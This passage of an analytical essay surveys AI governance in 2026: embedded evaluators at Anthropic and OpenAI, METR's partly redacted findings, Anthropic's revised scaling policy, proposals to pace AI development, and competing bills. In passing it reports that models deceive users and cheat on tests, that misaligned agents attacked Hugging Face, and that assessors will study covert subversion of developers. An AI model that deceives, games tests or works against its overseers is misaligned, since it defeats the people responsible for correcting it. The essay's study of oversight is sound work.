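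Outsiders can't properly check any of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason for anyone who fears a faster race, because rivals would surely copy a method that doubled the speed of AI research. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell which passages a company removed for safety and which for profit.

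METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

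In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, but it understated how close the company was to that threshold. This is probably the best single example of what access achieves, because nobody could have found the discrepancy from the public report alone.

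### Evaluators who move in

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working there, Anthropic committed to bringing in embedded evaluators, the first step in a three-step plan for pacing AI. Amodei wrote that they should verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

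The comparison with bank examiners is apt for what evaluators can see. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks throughout the year, so they learn things that a bank might leave out of a quarterly report. But examiners can also legally demand records, order changes and impose penalties. An embedded evaluator can ask questions and publish answers, but can't compel a company to hand over a document, delay a training run or withdraw a model. Even legal powers are not always enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

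Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

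Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), their access was close to that of the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. About nine of the eleven weeks METR spent on its acceleration study came before this arrangement was announced, so the study is only a partial test of it.

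Sam Altman promised "employee level" access at OpenAI on the same day as Anthropic's pledge. The company announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will study at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the quality of its monitoring |
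| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training |

These are useful questions, but the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's commitment.

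The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee warns Apollo about a problem that leaves no written trace, Apollo may be unable to report it. But Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

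Goodfire's role differs because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less independent scrutiny than an assessment written for the public.

### Can a guest be strict?

Critics of these arrangements point out that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, set a narrow scope for the evaluation, or replace a strict evaluator with a friendly one. METR's worries about discouraging other companies suggest that this power affects evaluators even when companies don't use it.

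Evaluators mostly reply that they can make their conditions public. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work so that readers can discount its findings accordingly. It calls this "meta-transparency". Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. This would let other scientists tell which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones.

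Publicity should work fairly well on a company that sells itself as careful, since expelling METR after a critical report would be embarrassing, but much less well on a company that never invited METR in.

More fundamentally, campaigners for a halt complain that evaluation can make continued scaling look responsible. If an outside team works inside Anthropic while the company doubles its speed, the public may assume that the team would stop anything dangerous, which it can't do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

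Cotra thinks evaluators should produce evidence rather than certificates. In her view, the science of loss of control is too immature for anyone to certify a company as safe, and companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. Published evidence would help rival companies learn from one another and let outside scientists, who gain less from speed, take part in setting standards. She thinks the risk will probably remain too high in the long run without shared standards across the whole industry and across borders.

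Apollo is more willing to test a company's claims. At OpenAI it will examine claims including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Claims this specific are worth testing because they can turn out to be false. But a company can also advertise a claim that passes the test, and many readers will take "we found no subversion" to mean "the model is safe".

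Cotra's approach carries less of this risk, but it needs evidence that companies will let evaluators publish. Her essay appeared in September, six weeks before METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Still, METR's headline result did not make Anthropic's pace look safe, and it gave campaigners for a halt an independent estimate they could not have produced from outside.

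### Following every procedure and still failing

A third objection applies to evaluators and companies alike. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the booster rockets' seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

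Nobody in this account has to be reckless or dishonest. Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms that produce the drift:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- A run of successes looks like proof of safety.
- Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Overseers grow close to the people they oversee.

They see all four in AI companies. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the next one becomes easier to approve, even though it may be far more capable. Companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and the other in 2019.

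The evidence for applying the idea of drift to AI is weaker than the historical cases suggest. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They admit that full evidence of drift exists only after a disaster, and that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. A company may revise its safety policy because of drift or because it has learned something.

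One possible way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting is to check whether its revisions follow new information about safety or moves by its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 provision for adjusting its requirements when a rival releases a risky model fits the pattern of drifting, since it ties safeguards directly to competition. The slower training after the Hugging Face attack fits the pattern of learning.

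The same test gives mixed results for evaluators. METR says its work relies on "strong working relationships" with companies, and Barkett and colleagues expect such relationships to weaken oversight. But METR's published criticism of Anthropic did not become gentler between May and November 2026, and METR's right to publish grew stronger.

Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who take no money from the companies they assess, can publish their own findings and don't need a company's cooperation to get access. They also want developers to show that a model is safe before moving to the next stage, and they think people who are not under pressure to release the model should have the power to halt its development. METR comes close to meeting the condition on money and has gained some freedom to publish, but it still needs a company's invitation to evaluate a model.

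## Promises to slow down or stop under stated conditions

Outside evaluators can warn that a model is dangerous, but only its developer or a government can stop work on it. Some developers have said in advance when they would stop. Under a conditional pause, a company keeps building until its models reach a stated level of ability, then stops unless the safeguards for that level are ready. For example, it might promise that once a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the company will train nothing stronger until it can reliably block requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft.

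The promise works only if people can tell when a model has reached the level and the company keeps its word even when rivals are close behind. Anthropic, which made the best-known promise of this kind, has struggled with both.

### Pause now or pause later

In 2023, opponents of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested argued that it would deprive alignment researchers of capable models. Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, wrote that September that researchers need to test their ideas on real systems, and that a pause would push them back towards theory. Amodei still holds a version of this view about 2023. He thinks people then had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?"

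The objection that a pause would leave safety researchers with too little to work on was never a strong one against a six-month pause, since they would have kept GPT-4 and had barely begun to study it. It is even weaker now, because models can deceive their users and cheat on tests, which would give researchers plenty to study during a pause.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made the case for conditional pauses in October 2023. He argued that a pause without a condition for ending it will run out with nothing solved. He also thought companies would agree more readily to stop if a specific danger arose later than to stop immediately, and that governments could later turn the companies' policies into law.

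Campaigners for a halt distrusted such promises, and ControlAI campaigned against "responsible scaling" before the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Critics argued that safety frameworks made a moratorium look extreme, because a company that promised to stop later if necessary seemed more reasonable than anyone who wanted to stop now. It is hard to tell how much the frameworks affected opinion. The critics also warned that companies could rewrite their own conditions, as Anthropic later did.

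### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to move to a stricter level when its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later.

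The table lists the changes that matter most for pausing, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| **October 2024** | It keeps the promise, adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and stops treating the ability to copy itself and survive alone as an automatic trigger |
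| **March 2025** | It drops a promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching the one below |
| **May 2025** | It excludes all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its level 3 security must stop |
| **February 2026** | It replaces the promise to pause with plans, recommendations and conditions that depend on competitors |
| **April 2026** | It adds that it may consider pausing even when those conditions do not apply |
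| **July 2026** | It narrows the AI research threshold to cases in which progress itself is speeding up |

Some of the early changes had good reasons. In 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent testing had taken time its teams could have spent designing better tests. The change of May 2025 looks worse, since Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month it first took effect. Anthropic argued that level 3 mainly addresses biological and chemical weapons, and that many people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee.

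Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with forcing the company to develop classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. The policy made them a condition of launching a model, so staff had to finish them.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

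Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one** | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
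| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument** | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| **A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic rewrote the policy with that situation in mind. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

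Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison in a published report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve that report. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis", and it is essentially the replaceability argument as a company procedure. The approval is a real but limited check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

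### Why Anthropic changed it

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's announcement gives a fuller explanation.

Part of the problem was that it was hard to measure whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had expected this to be clear when it happened, and to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

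The other problem was that Anthropic doubted it could meet the levels above level 3 without help, though it could implement its level 3 safeguards alone. It cited RAND's finding that nobody can yet protect model weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models became this dangerous, but the political climate had turned against regulation.

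Changing the policy openly was more honest than keeping the promise but defining the higher levels so loosely that Anthropic would always meet them. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a poor reason to drop a pause, because it is a reason to stop earlier. Anthropic roughly followed that reasoning at level 3, when it adopted the safeguards without proof that it needed them. Competition is the stronger reason, but it makes the revision look like drift, since Anthropic loosened its safety rules partly because its rivals had not adopted similar ones.

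### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. But employees had often described the policy to outsiders as binding. One critic remembers more than a dozen such conversations, in which employees were usually contrasting the policy with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward.

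Anthropic therefore probably complied with the wording of its policy while disappointing people who had reasonably relied on it. They lost protection in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A company gives up much less by keeping a promise to delay only while it is comfortably ahead.

### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026, four months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement. The essay concerned a future system that could design and develop its own successor without human help. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the institute stressed that no such system existed yet, but raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that each company could verify.

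In July, employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that had 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,224 a day later. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. But they asked the US government only to help develop tools for pacing AI, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

That restraint brought together people who wanted different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder.

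Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to a count that Zvi reproduces, the early signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. They also included senior researchers, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders, which gives the letter more weight than the percentages alone would. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing, which matters because pacing fails if one frontier company refuses to join.

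Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories had softened the message to get more support. They began by writing that AI could bring a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, but announce that it could greatly improve people's commutes. Officials would close such a bridge at once. He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because that potential includes killing everyone. He welcomed the signatories' admission that society may need to buy time, though he doubted that the security measures they wanted would be worth much.

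Soares is right that a reader could finish the letter without learning that many signatories fear extinction. But his side would still benefit if governments did what the signatories ask. Barnett and Scher, writing for MIRI, want governments to be able to stop AI development, which would require much the same means of checking what each company and country is doing. ControlAI's goal is further from the letter's, because it wants to prohibit superintelligence and companies that slow down would still be working towards it.

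### Amodei's plan

By September the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubted that companies could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei cites Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* as evidence that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI development had sped up since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors, and it might outpace people's ability to control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions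 of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

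Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm this, but that it "does not mean halting model training". In principle this could be quite strict, because a company that never satisfied the outsiders could never proceed. The plan does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who could enforce that standard.

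In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. He also argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Some people at the companies agree with him about who should decide, including Jason Wolfe, who signed the July letter and supported OpenAI's stated view that democratic processes, not individual companies, should set the pace of AI.

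### The threshold in November

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if the rate of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, provided that AI plausibly contributes a lot to the doubling and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

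Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed over the two weeks before. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the 10 November filing it said it had met the threshold because of its overall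 rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones.

These statements can all be true, and counting expectations is sensible because test scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Five days before the filing, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But outsiders cannot check a judgement that depends on forecasts they have not seen, and METR lists forecasts about future models among the evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing.

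Under the policy of 2023, crossing a threshold this serious would have obliged Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready or to pause. Under the new policy, it calls for work that the company has planned anyway:

- ambitious research into securing its models against the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI then searches for suspicious behaviour by people or models
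- systematic checks of Claude's alignment
- internal tests that find more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do
- published risk reports, with outside review

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished building the jailbreak tests on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing them with bounty programmes for its biological weapons filters.

The appendix probably did not require a delay either. Anthropic was not clearly ahead, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. It also could not easily have had strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk, because OpenAI's chief scientist doubted that anyone had. Anthropic could therefore cross its threshold for recursive self-improvement without triggering any promise to slow down.

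### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic still slowed down somewhat. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

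Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The delayed training and the paused releases amount to conditional pauses, which Anthropic had stopped promising in February. They suggest that critics who expected the company to do nothing that interfered with its business were too pessimistic. A six-week delay gives up half of a three-month lead over a rival. But the company can end an experiment whenever it likes, whereas breaking a promise would at least have damaged its reputation.

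Amodei also announced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but its safety and security researchers may use it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

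The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude remain before nobody can stop the technology. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

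Häggström's method gives a more favourable result for the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

| Length of each wait | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| **14 days** | 84 days |
| **60 days** | 360 days |
| **90 days** | 540 days |

All three totals are probably too high, because researchers would keep using older models to improve AI during each wait. Anthropic's wait is far too short by Amodei's own estimate of how much time would help.

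Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. He supports what its advocates call SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander argued against this idea in late 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it. Buterin is better known for promoting defensive technology, so calls for a company to stop alone no longer come only from organisations that campaign for a halt.

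If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the world loses the benefit of that company's care. Stopping is better if it shocks governments into acting or leads rivals to slow down. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, because when it held back the first Claude in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. But a small company's silence about an unreleased model is a poor guide to what would happen if a leading company publicly stopped training and said that AI was too dangerous to build.

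### Agreements between competitors

A joint slowdown would avoid putting one company at a disadvantage to the rest, but it could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and Felstead warns that it might prevent frontier companies from agreeing to pause. Slowing down for safety reasons may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

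Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a valid reason to ask the government for rules. But it does not stop a company from pausing alone, and it would not stop companies from obeying a law that required them all to pause.

Companies also have to worry about who gains from a slowdown. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, so rivals may suspect a company in Anthropic's position of trying to protect its lead. A waiting period for record-setting models instead holds back the leader while others catch up, which may explain why Anthropic won't adopt a 60- or 90-day wait alone. Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly backed Amodei's September plan, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, opposed it.

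Anthropic also has an interest in speed. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He concluded in October that Anthropic would not go beyond embedded evaluators without the rest of the industry. The delay and the waiting period that Amodei announced a month later partly proved him wrong. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors seem not to have minded, though they may have thought the measures too mild to cost much.

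### What binds anyone

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay when clearly ahead, or when all rivals are careful** | Anthropic | In its policy, which it can revise |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and, on narrower terms, OpenAI | At work in both companies |
| **Later start for the next model** | Anthropic | January at the earliest |
| **14-day wait** | Anthropic | An experiment |
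| **60- to 90-day wait** | Nobody | Amodei's proposal for a law |
| **Common limits on speed** | Nobody | Amodei's request to democratic governments and companies |
| **Tools for pacing the whole frontier** | Nobody | The July signatories' request to the US government |

Every promise accepted so far is voluntary. California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic meets those requirements mainly through documents separate from its scaling policy. Legislation in Congress had largely stalled by the end of November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), though the Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Anthropic had not added the waiting period to its scaling policy either; the July 2026 version was still current when Anthropic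 (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Inevitable for one company or for everyone?

The companies still believe advanced AI is coming. In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it depends on what authoritarian states would do if other countries offered to stop too.

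The companies' view of speed has changed. The signatories of the July letter ask for tools to pace frontier AI development as a whole, so they treat it as inevitable only in the sense that no single actor can stop it. Campaigners for a halt can accept that too.

The view that governments could control the speed of AI is hard to reconcile with the view that they could not stop it. Amodei wants a law with capability thresholds that would block the training or release of any model whose safety had not kept pace. If no company could meet the standard, frontier training would stop everywhere the law applied. A government that could enforce such a law, and check that China was enforcing one too, would have most of what it needs for a halt. The remaining disagreement would be about whether a halt is desirable and how much evidence of safety a company should have to provide before continuing.

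Amodei also makes one promise that does not depend on competitors. If Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, he writes, "we would stop". This fits the argument for careful entry, because in the entry model a careful company does good only because its own risk is lower than its rivals', and that advantage largely disappears if nobody can build advanced AI safely. But Amodei names no test that would lead the company to that conclusion, and no one outside it who could decide that it should stop.

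## What these organisations ask of governments

Organisations that work within AI development have asked governments for published safety policies, testing, incident reports and controls on exporting AI chips. They have mostly not asked for laws that would give someone outside a company the power to make it stop. Campaigners for a halt want a ban on superintelligence, or licensing that would block dangerous systems.

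### A fine, a court order or twenty years in prison

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best-known law that the first group has won. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe their risk assessments when they release a frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company this large, but no official can use the law to block a model.

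Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, outside evaluators would check developers' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

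On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the main bill in favour of a halt, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a system for reviewing models. The agency would look for dangerous capabilities at every stage of a model's life and supervise their removal. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

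| | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main requirement** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Submit to outside evaluation | Build no superintelligence, and pause advanced development until rules exist |
| **Who enforces it** | California's attorney general | Commerce Department, through a federal court | A new cabinet-level agency |
| **Main sanction** | Up to $1 million per violation | Court order blocking a model | "Corporate death penalty" for companies, up to 20 years in prison for people |
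| **Position in early December 2026** | In force | Anthropic has promised to revise it | Not law |

A corporate death penalty usually means dissolving the company. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI defines AGI in similar terms, so a company that announced it had built AGI would come close to admitting a crime under the bill. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone would have to test for that ability, so a ban would require evaluators as much as Anthropic's draft does.

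*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Evan Hubinger argued in 2023 that governments could turn such promises into law, and Sanders and Casar tried to do so seven months after Anthropic had replaced its own promise. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an attempt by British lawmakers to ban superintelligence and reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

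### "All that was possible"

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why his company had asked for so little. He wrote that people who worried about AI could see where it was heading, while most policymakers saw something closer to the latest consumer app. Safety advocates therefore concentrated on policies that would keep options open or show governments what was coming, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote.

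Politics aside, he also argued that a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He expected disclosure to produce the evidence for a better law later. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on this basis.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence now existed, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws. He now wanted powerful models regulated like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block any model that failed. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but said we should not "get ahead of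 ourselves". Sanders and Casar made the nuclear comparison in September, so part of their disagreement with Amodei is about whether AI has already reached that point.

Uncertainty was a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules in 2024, but a weaker reason to give regulators no power to act, since Congress could have created an agency and let it write the rules as it learned. The political half of the argument also has a problem, because California's legislature passed a bill that year that went considerably further than disclosure.

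### SB 1047 and SB 53

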